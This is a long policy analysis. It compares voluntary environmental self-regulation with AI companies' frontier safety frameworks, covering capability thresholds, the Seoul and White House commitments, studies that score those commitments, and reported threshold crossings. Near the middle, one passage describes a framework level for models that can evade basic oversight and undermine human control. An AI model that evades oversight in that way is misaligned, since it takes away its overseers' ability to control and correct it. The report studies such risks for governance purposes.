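The EPA used the Toxics Release Inventory to set its baseline and to choose which companies to write to first, the 600 with the largest releases of the target chemicals. The inventory also exposed polluters whether or not they joined the program. Voluntary reports are a poor substitute, because companies can choose what to disclose. Vidovic and Khanna cite research which found that companies in a US register of voluntary greenhouse gas reductions disclosed their results strategically, and that the cuts they reported may have been only greenwash.

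Companies also had reason to expect stricter rules. Bi and Khanna found that plants were more likely to join in counties that violated national air-quality standards, where regulators were likely to demand more of them. Innes and Sam (2008) tested whether companies joined 33/50 with government enforcement in mind. They are among the researchers who concluded that the programme reduced pollution.

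The threat of regulation makes a voluntary programme harder to evaluate. If the government hints that it will regulate a whole industry unless pollution falls, companies outside the programme have a reason to cut pollution too. The threat may then greatly reduce pollution without creating any difference between members and non-members. It can also make a programme look successful when its members were preparing for a law they expected anyway.

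### Legal duties that nobody checks

Companies also fall short of legal duties, such as the inventory's requirement that each plant report its production as a ratio of the previous year's. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter the correct figure, 0.8, or might enter 8 or 80. They concluded that in practice the ratio does not track yearly changes in output. Routine checks of the forms would almost certainly catch a hundredfold error. King and Lenox used this ratio to estimate the size of plants in earlier years, which is another reason for caution about their results.

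The figures for releases are more useful, but GAO still found it hard to tell whether the reductions companies reported were valid and permanent. A legal requirement to publish figures does not ensure that they are accurate.

Some plants also broke binding limits on pollution. Vidovic and Khanna mention two earlier studies that used plants' inspections and penalties under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, to help predict which plants would join 33/50. Penalties could not have helped with this if nearly every plant had obeyed the law. Inspectors found those breaches and may have missed others at plants they rarely visited. The counties that violated air-quality standards are further evidence that legally binding limits are not always met.

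### What the successes had in common

The clearest success among industry codes comes from nuclear power. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The institute inspected its members and had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Responsible Care had no such backing when King and Lenox studied it.

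Outsiders also need to see results. King and Lenox concluded that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and able to investigate individual companies. They noted that their study would have been almost impossible in many other industries, where companies don't have to publish comparable data.

Outside audits have helped in some programmes. Two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified plants reduced their pollution by more than uncertified ones. Vidovic and colleagues describe these studies as the most systematic on the subject. But Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001 and got no measurable benefit, so an audit of management systems is not enough by itself. A measurable goal probably helps too. The 33/50 programme had one, and Bi and Khanna found that the programme worked,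 whereas a company could satisfy Responsible Care's pollution code with almost any reduction.

The accident study suggests that voluntary standards are more likely to work when the actions they call for already benefit the company. King later added, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes also give their members a forum for negotiating new rules as circumstances change.

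Nuclear power companies also had an advantage that other industries can't easily copy. There were few of them, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent heavily on safety was less likely to lose business to one that didn't. The leading AI companies are also few, but they compete intensely, and one that delays a model to meet its own threshold may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait.

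## What do AI companies' capability thresholds commit them to?

AI companies wrote their own thresholds, so what a company has committed to do when a model becomes dangerous depends on the wording it chose. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all start with a harm the company fears and end with safeguards. They differ in which intermediate steps they fix in advance and which they leave to the company's judgement at the time.

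### The steps of a capability threshold

To set a capability threshold, a company starts from a harm, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people, and asks what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm more likely. The threshold is a written description of that ability. For a biological attack, the worrying ability is helping someone without specialist training get past the steps where they would otherwise fail. Reciting facts about biology isn't enough, because people can already find those in a library.

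Testers can't directly check whether a model could help novices build a weapon, since that would mean helping them build one, so they rely on indirect tests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) how Anthropic assessed its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. It also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and gave it a public set of biology questions. Such tests can overstate or understate the danger. A model may do well in a written exam but be useless for laboratory work, and testers who prompt it poorly may miss an ability that a determined attacker would find.

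Models can improve a lot between two rounds of testing, so a company may set a warning level below the threshold. Suppose a score of 80 would suggest real danger, scores rise by about 10 points between rounds, and the warning level is 75. A model that scores 74 would not trigger the warning, but its successor may score 84. A warning level of 70 would have given the company one round's notice.

Someone then has to decide whether the results show that the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company may be committed to two kinds of safeguard. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from the model, for example through filters or by closing accounts. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who has the weights can remove the deployment safeguards. A company that commits to having safeguards in place only before release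 can keep training the model, and let its own staff use it, without them.

### What twelve companies' frameworks have in common

METR compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine contain capability thresholds; those from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA do not. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Seven companies say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it. The most common dangers in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

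These counts record whether an element is present but give little indication of how firm it is. METR counts both Meta and xAI as having thresholds, for example. Meta says it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical level and no safeguard can reduce the risk. But it defines its thresholds by what frontier AI would "uniquely enable", so an ability that people could already get elsewhere may not count. xAI has numerical thresholds, which are easier to check than most, but describes them as ones it "may utilize".

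Two of the documents that METR compared are also out of date, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published new versions. Anthropic now promises to halt development only in certain competitive situations.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes.

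In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Novices are people with a basic relevant technical background, and the comparison is with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. A model counts as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

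The Critical level for cybersecurity is more specific. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

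OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and to have suitable security controls while it develops the model. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards against the risks of development itself, whether or not it plans a release. However, the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also judges for itself what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the document sets no level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment". It also says OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

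OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how each harm could come about. A model must then pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), which summarises an account that OpenAI published in November 2026. The advisory group may examine these decisions but does not have to, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

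These terms may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, but OpenAI was still applying the Critical threshold in September.

### Anthropic's safety levels and its two weapons thresholds

Anthropic used to define AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as lists of safeguards that a model would need once it reached a given capability. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, uses ASLs only for safeguards that Anthropic already has, so it contains no list of ASL-4 safeguards for future models. Anthropic found such lists too rigid and now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

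For each threshold, the policy gives Anthropic's own plan and, separately, more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, so the most demanding standards in the document aren't promises. It reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

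Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The policy doesn't number them, but Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models. According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain existing types of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use them.

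CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Anthropic introduced this wording in May 2026 and, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, described it as a clarification of the old wording.

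At CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous exchanges), controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security measures. At CB-2, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to an attack. The recommendation for the industry at CB-2 is much stricter. Even a well-funded group should be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model, which would probably require the fourth level on a security scale developed by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own promises at CB-2 don't include this level of security.

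Anthropic has not set a warning level, and it says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

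Neither weapons threshold comes with a promise to delay a release. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, and only in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead, and that promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has one. The other is when every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has strong safeguards, which Anthropic must then match.

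Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more exact than those for weapons. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make training three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Progress has doubled in speed if one year brings the gain of two such years, which is 81-fold (9 × 9).

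### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, sets them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for AI research. It also adds Tracked Capability Levels for some abilities that could cause significant but less than severe harm.

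A model reaches the critical capability level (CCL) for weapons if the help it gives to people with low to medium resources would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. For example, if a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the additional expected harm would be 20 deaths a year. No laboratory test can measure this increase, so the company also has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. The framework doesn't specify how large the increase must be to reach the CCL.

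Of the three companies, Google DeepMind describes the warning step most fully. Its testers run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a CCL. They compare the results, along with expert opinion, against an alert threshold, which is meant to be crossed if the model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If that happens, the company must assess how close the model is and write a response plan. If the model still seems far from the CCL and the risk seems acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold, which can be sensible if the original was too cautious. But the framework gives no values for the alert thresholds, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had changed one or whether it had a good reason to.

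When a model reaches a critical capability level, staff must write a safety case, which is an argument, open to assessment by others, that the risk is acceptably low. The public release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function", which the framework doesn't name, has accepted the safety case. At the levels for weapons and cyberattacks, these deployment safeguards are required only before release outside Google, so the company can use the model internally or develop it further without them. At the levels for AI research, they're also required before high-risk internal uses.

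Google DeepMind may consider what is already on the market when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another company's model is equally capable and poorly protected, releasing one more adds little risk by itself, but this reasoning allows the least careful company to lower the standard for the others. The framework also recommends a security level for each CCL, but the company may accept a lower one if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models.

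### Duties, intentions and discretion

The table sorts some of the key phrases by how much freedom they leave the company. A duty is something the company says it will do, an intention is something it expects or tries to do, and discretion leaves the choice open. Even the duties are self-imposed, and OpenAI may adjust its duties if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

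| Company | Words | What they concern | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized" | Releasing a High model | Duty |
| OpenAI | "require safeguards even during the development" | Developing a Critical model | Duty |
| Anthropic | "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | A model at CB-1 | Duty |
| Anthropic | "expect to continuously meet the criteria" | The industry recommendation at CB-1 | Intention |
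| Anthropic | "would strongly consider pausing" | Delays outside its two competitive situations | Discretion |
| Google DeepMind | "only after the appropriate governance function determines" | Releasing a model at a CCL | Duty |
| Google DeepMind | "aim to share relevant information" | Telling governments about a serious unmitigated risk | Intention |
| Google DeepMind | "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate" | Security below the recommended level | Discretion |

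Anthropic's duty at CB-1 is the easiest to check because it refers to protections that already exist. The policy says the classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic introduced, so an outsider who found the new ones easier to get past would have evidence of a breach. An outsider can't test "sufficiently minimized" this way. Google DeepMind's governance body has to make a decision before release, but almost any decision would satisfy the wording.

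### Precautionary classification

Most of these duties begin only when the company concludes that its model has reached a threshold, which may be hard to establish. A company that treats its model as having reached the threshold as a precaution applies the safeguards without having to establish that it has.

OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra before concluding that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it said that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI had nevertheless paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It had taken a similar approach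 to biology in 2025. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it now believed that the model met the threshold. In late August, a count of threshold crossings would therefore have included Astra if it was based on OpenAI's conduct, but not if it was based on OpenAI's formal findings.

A company that adds safeguards as a precaution doesn't first have to prove that its model is dangerous, which would be slow and expensive. A convincing uplift trial needs many volunteers and weeks of laboratory work, and even then it uses a harmless substitute for the real task. A company that waited for proof might leave a dangerous model unprotected. But safeguards added early may restrict a harmless model and block legitimate biologists or security researchers.

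Treating a model as having reached a threshold when the company is unsure also lowers the probability at which safeguards are due. Suppose a company says that a model has or lacks a capability only when it is at least 95% sure. A model with a 40% chance of having the capability fits neither statement. If the company treats every such model as having reached the threshold, safeguards are due at any probability above 5%. None of the three frameworks gives such a figure, so a company could let its cutoff rise from 5% to 20% and release a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous without changing the text of its framework.

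Whether a company says it "cannot rule out" a capability also depends on how well it has tested its model. If two companies have equally poor tests, one may be unable to rule out a capability that its model lacks, while the other may take a low score as reassurance and announce that its model is below the threshold. Outsiders who see only the announcements cannot check either one without the test results and the standard of proof that the company applied.

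Google DeepMind has written this uncertainty into one of its definitions. A model reaches the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control.

### One model under three frameworks

Kestrel is a hypothetical model that has taken five biology tests. Passing a test means showing a worrying ability. Kestrel passes a written exam, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a planning exercise and a test of reading technical images. The fifth test is an uplift trial in which 40 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task. Nine of the 20 novices who have Kestrel's help finish the task, compared with five of the 20 who have only a search engine.

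Outside experts disagree about the trial. Some call it a pass, because nearly twice as many people finished the task with the model as without it, and the result fits the other four. Others point out that if Kestrel were no help, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 16% of the time. They also doubt that the harmless task is hard enough to represent a weapon. None of the three frameworks specifies how many tests a model must pass or gives these experts a vote.

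OpenAI would have to decide whether Kestrel gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. The search-engine group is a reasonable stand-in for that baseline. If OpenAI decided that Kestrel does, or that it couldn't rule this out, it would have to treat Kestrel as High, with security controls during development and no release until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. It could adjust these requirements if a rival had already released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If it decided that the trial showed no meaningful help, the biology threshold would require nothing further. Deciding whether Kestrel had reached the Critical level would take different evidence, because that level concerns experts making new threats or a model that works without people.

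Anthropic would ask whether Kestrel significantly helps people with basic training, which is its CB-1 threshold. If so, the model would need protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic already has these in place, so it could extend them to Kestrel without settling whether the model meets CB-1. If it judged Kestrel significantly more capable than the models it had already analysed, it would have to publish a risk analysis at release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide, and the experts' doubts would not trigger any promise to delay. The trial would provide little evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams of scientists, because its 20 participants were novices.

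Four passes could well trigger Google DeepMind's alert threshold. The company would then have to assess how close Kestrel was to the CCL, consulting outside experts "as needed". If it found the model still far from the CCL, it could continue and perhaps change the alert threshold. If it found that Kestrel had reached only the lower, tracked level, it would need deployment safeguards and an internal decision that the remaining risk was acceptable before a general release. If Kestrel had reached the CCL, the company would also need a safety case, and either the recommended security or a finding that its existing security was adequate. Whatever it found, it could keep training Kestrel while it wrote the safety case, provided it judged the model's security adequate.

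## How many companies have adopted thresholds, and how fully?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written some of the most detailed safety frameworks in the industry. Other companies have written much less, and several have published nothing even though they promised to. They made that promise in connection with a May 2024 summit in Seoul, hosted by the South Korean and UK governments.

### The Seoul commitments

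Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the start of the summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA.

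Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to set thresholds in its framework at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. It could change its approach later, but it had to explain why publicly.

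Companies could base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model. But the text adds a condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A company that promises only to avoid "unacceptable" risk has arguably not met this condition.

Because the commitments called for a public document by a fixed date, anyone can see who kept this part of the promise. However, nobody was assigned to check, and there was no penalty for missing the date. Governments showed little interest in following up at the Paris summit. Transformer's newsletter report *Leaked* noted that the text of the summit's statement did not build on any of the commitments from earlier summits. METR, the non-profit that compared the frameworks, kept a public list of who had published.

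### Who published

An early version of METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, dates from around the time of the Paris summit and contains eleven frameworks, including one that xAI had marked as a draft. METR had added NVIDIA's framework by March 2025, and the total has stayed at twelve since then.

| What the company had published | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A framework by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 10 |
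| Only a draft by the deadline, and a final version in August 2025 | xAI | 1 |
| A framework by March 2025, apparently just after the deadline | NVIDIA | 1 |
| A document that does not deal with severe risks from frontier models | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

The first row slightly overstates adoption, because OpenAI still labelled the framework it adopted in 2023 a beta version. NVIDIA's lateness may be excusable, because some of the four later signatories may have had only days to write anything. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the commitments, recorded new signatories on 7 February 2025. IBM summarised the AI governance it already had, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

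So 12 of the 20 signatories, or 60%, have published a framework. If only frameworks with capability thresholds count, the number falls to nine.

Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments did not prompt all twelve. But several of the others appeared in the days around the Paris summit, and it's hard to explain that timing except by the deadline. The commitments therefore probably caused some companies to write frameworks that they would otherwise have written later or not at all.

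The six companies in the last row are the clearest case of stalled implementation. At least two of them still had no published framework 16 months after their deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating by a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, found none from Mistral or Zhipu (now called Z.ai) in evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

The commitments don't exempt companies that have fallen behind from the deadline. Some of the six might say that they don't build frontier models, which the commitments define as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but Cohere and Naver published frameworks without being at the frontier. Lack of expertise is also a weak excuse, because METR offers sample frameworks that a company could adapt, including one for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier.

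Z.ai's case may be different. The institute's reviewers say it leaves the most extreme risks to government guidance, and a company that expects the Chinese state to set its limits may see little reason to set its own. That could explain why Z.ai has not published thresholds, although it promised to.

### The White House commitments

Publishing a framework is only one promise, and it is easy to verify. In 2023 the White House obtained a broader set of voluntary commitments, which researchers have since checked one by one. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. These commitments contained no capability thresholds, but they are still useful evidence because nine of the 16 companies also signed at Seoul, NVIDIA joined the Seoul commitments later, and all 16 knew there was no penalty for breaking their commitments.

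In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company has security practices for the weights, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company scored a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, so press reports and leaks did not count.

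Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
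|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues give two averages for model weights because they score Palantir, a data-analysis company, at 0% in one place and 100% in another. With either figure, model weights has the lowest average of the eight. At least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point. Apart from Palantir, none scored more than two of the three points.

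The highest score is partly an artefact of the scoring method. Eight of the companies make no models that produce audio or images, but they received full points for marking such content because they had nothing to mark. This gave each of them four of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points. By contrast, some of the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights had few weights to protect, because they largely don't develop models.

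The more serious limitation is that the study measures disclosure. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as a company with no protection. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. The low score for model weights therefore shows only that outsiders could not tell how well the weights were protected. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had published evidence for each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible without helping thieves.

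Errors in the companies' favour are possible too. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step because the commitment did not define what would be enough. They were stricter with Salesforce, a business software company. It cited its reward scheme for reporting security flaws as proof of compliance, but got no point because it had not stated that the scheme covered its AI systems.

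The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The extra two months can't explain much of that difference, because both groups had over 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. This is selection bias again, but here the early joiners were better than the rest, whereas the companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier. The study can't show how much any company changed because it signed.

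### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the twelve published frameworks in much more detail. They work at or with SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They scored only what each framework commits the company to, not the company's other publications or its conduct.

Their 65 criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapted risk management in aviation, nuclear power, banking and similar industries to AI. In those industries a company is supposed to decide first how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Since it can't observe that risk directly, it then chooses a measure of danger and a measure of how well its safeguards work, and links the two. An AI company might decide that once a model passes 70% of a set of biology tests, its filters must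 stop 99% of attempts to misuse it. If the filters can't reach 99%, the company stops work on the model. The company should also be able to show why those two numbers keep the risk below the level it chose.

Other criteria concern the people who apply the rules. These criteria cover whether an AI company's framework provides for roles like those of risk officers and internal auditors at banks, who don't answer to the managers whose decisions they examine.

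Each criterion received a score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, for an average of 34%.

Anthropic had the highest score, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20%, Microsoft and Amazon with 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA with 16% each, Magic with 11%, Naver with 10% and Cohere with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which may have contributed to its third place. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored.

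### Ceremony or immaturity?

Stelling and colleagues caution that a score as low as 18% may be natural for such a young field. Nuclear power and aviation developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. The criteria are also deliberately aspirational. The study did not score an airline or a nuclear operator, so nobody knows what a mature company would score.

If immaturity explained everything, companies would fall short mainly where no one has yet worked out what to do. One way to test this is to combine the best scores that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these provisions would score 54%. Every company could therefore have reached 54% by copying the others, while the remaining 46 points are for things that none of the twelve has fully managed.

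| Group of criteria | Median score | Score from copying the best of the twelve | Share of the median company's shortfall that copying would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 69% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 42% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 37% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | 27% |
| All 65 criteria | 18% | 54% | 44% |

In governance, the median company falls 80 points short of full marks and could gain 55 of those points (69%) by copying other companies. In risk analysis, it falls 83 points short and could gain only 22 this way. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may have an adoption problem, because companies don't take up good practices that already exist, while risk analysis may have an innovation problem.

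Some of the missing measures don't need a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve frameworks don't mention internal audit of AI risks. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA are among the seven, though companies of that size surely employ internal auditors for other purposes. Only G42 has set up a proper management committee for AI risk. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6%, but in that case companies can fairly argue that researchers don't yet know what would work.

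Some low scores reflect open disagreement with part of the standard, rather than pretended compliance or an immature framework. Cohere left nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI out of its framework because it considers the research on those dangers too weak to act on. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks emphasise risks specific to particular uses, not only catastrophic ones.

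A high score also doesn't rule out that a company adopted its framework mainly for show. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability. The leaders may have something to learn from these companies, but a company whose models are nowhere near dangerous can promise annual external audits or a halt to development more easily than one that may soon have to keep the promise. Leading companies can also fail to act on their commitments. xAI's framework committed it to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

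Immaturity should also lessen with time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its July 2026 edition both graded companies' safety frameworks using indicators that SaferAI developed.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | F | D- |
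| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Grades rose for three companies, fell for two and stayed the same for three. Each grade is an average of opinions from experts who could weight the indicators as they liked, so a change of one step may mean little. Alibaba rose from an F without having published a framework, and the institute explains that the company's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. Meta's improvement looks more substantial, since the reviewers credited it with a fuller account of how its models could cause harm. But this isn't clear evidence that the voluntary system is maturing, because Meta and four others published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached.

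Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the July report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode. The grades for frameworks don't show a general decline, though the report found that leading companies had weakened their promises to pause. Of the published frameworks, xAI's shows the strongest signs of being ceremonial. xAI met the Paris deadline with only a draft, and its grade fell between the two editions. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that links reaching a threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

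## What did companies do when a model reached a threshold?

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises. These promises require little of a company until it has a model that might be dangerous, and few companies have reported having one. Nearly all the documented cases come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they date from spring 2025 or later.

### Crossings and near-crossings

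Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one of its uplift trials, people with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet.

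OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability anyway.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025, and its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for weapons that August. An alert is an early warning that a model may be approaching a critical capability level (CCL), so neither result counted as crossing one.

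| Date and model | Threshold | Finding and evidence | Safeguard due | Action | Who judged or checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert threshold for cyberattacks | Reached, on cyber tests | Assessment and response plan | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards | Google DeepMind |
| May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | Weapons threshold for ASL-3 | Not ruled out, partly because of uplift trials | ASL-3 safeguards | Applied them at release | Anthropic |
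| July 2025, ChatGPT agent | High in biology | No definitive evidence, treated as High | Safeguards before release | Applied them at release | OpenAI; the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards |
| August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold for weapons | Reached, on tests of technical knowledge | Assessment and response plan | Further tests and planned safeguards | Google DeepMind |
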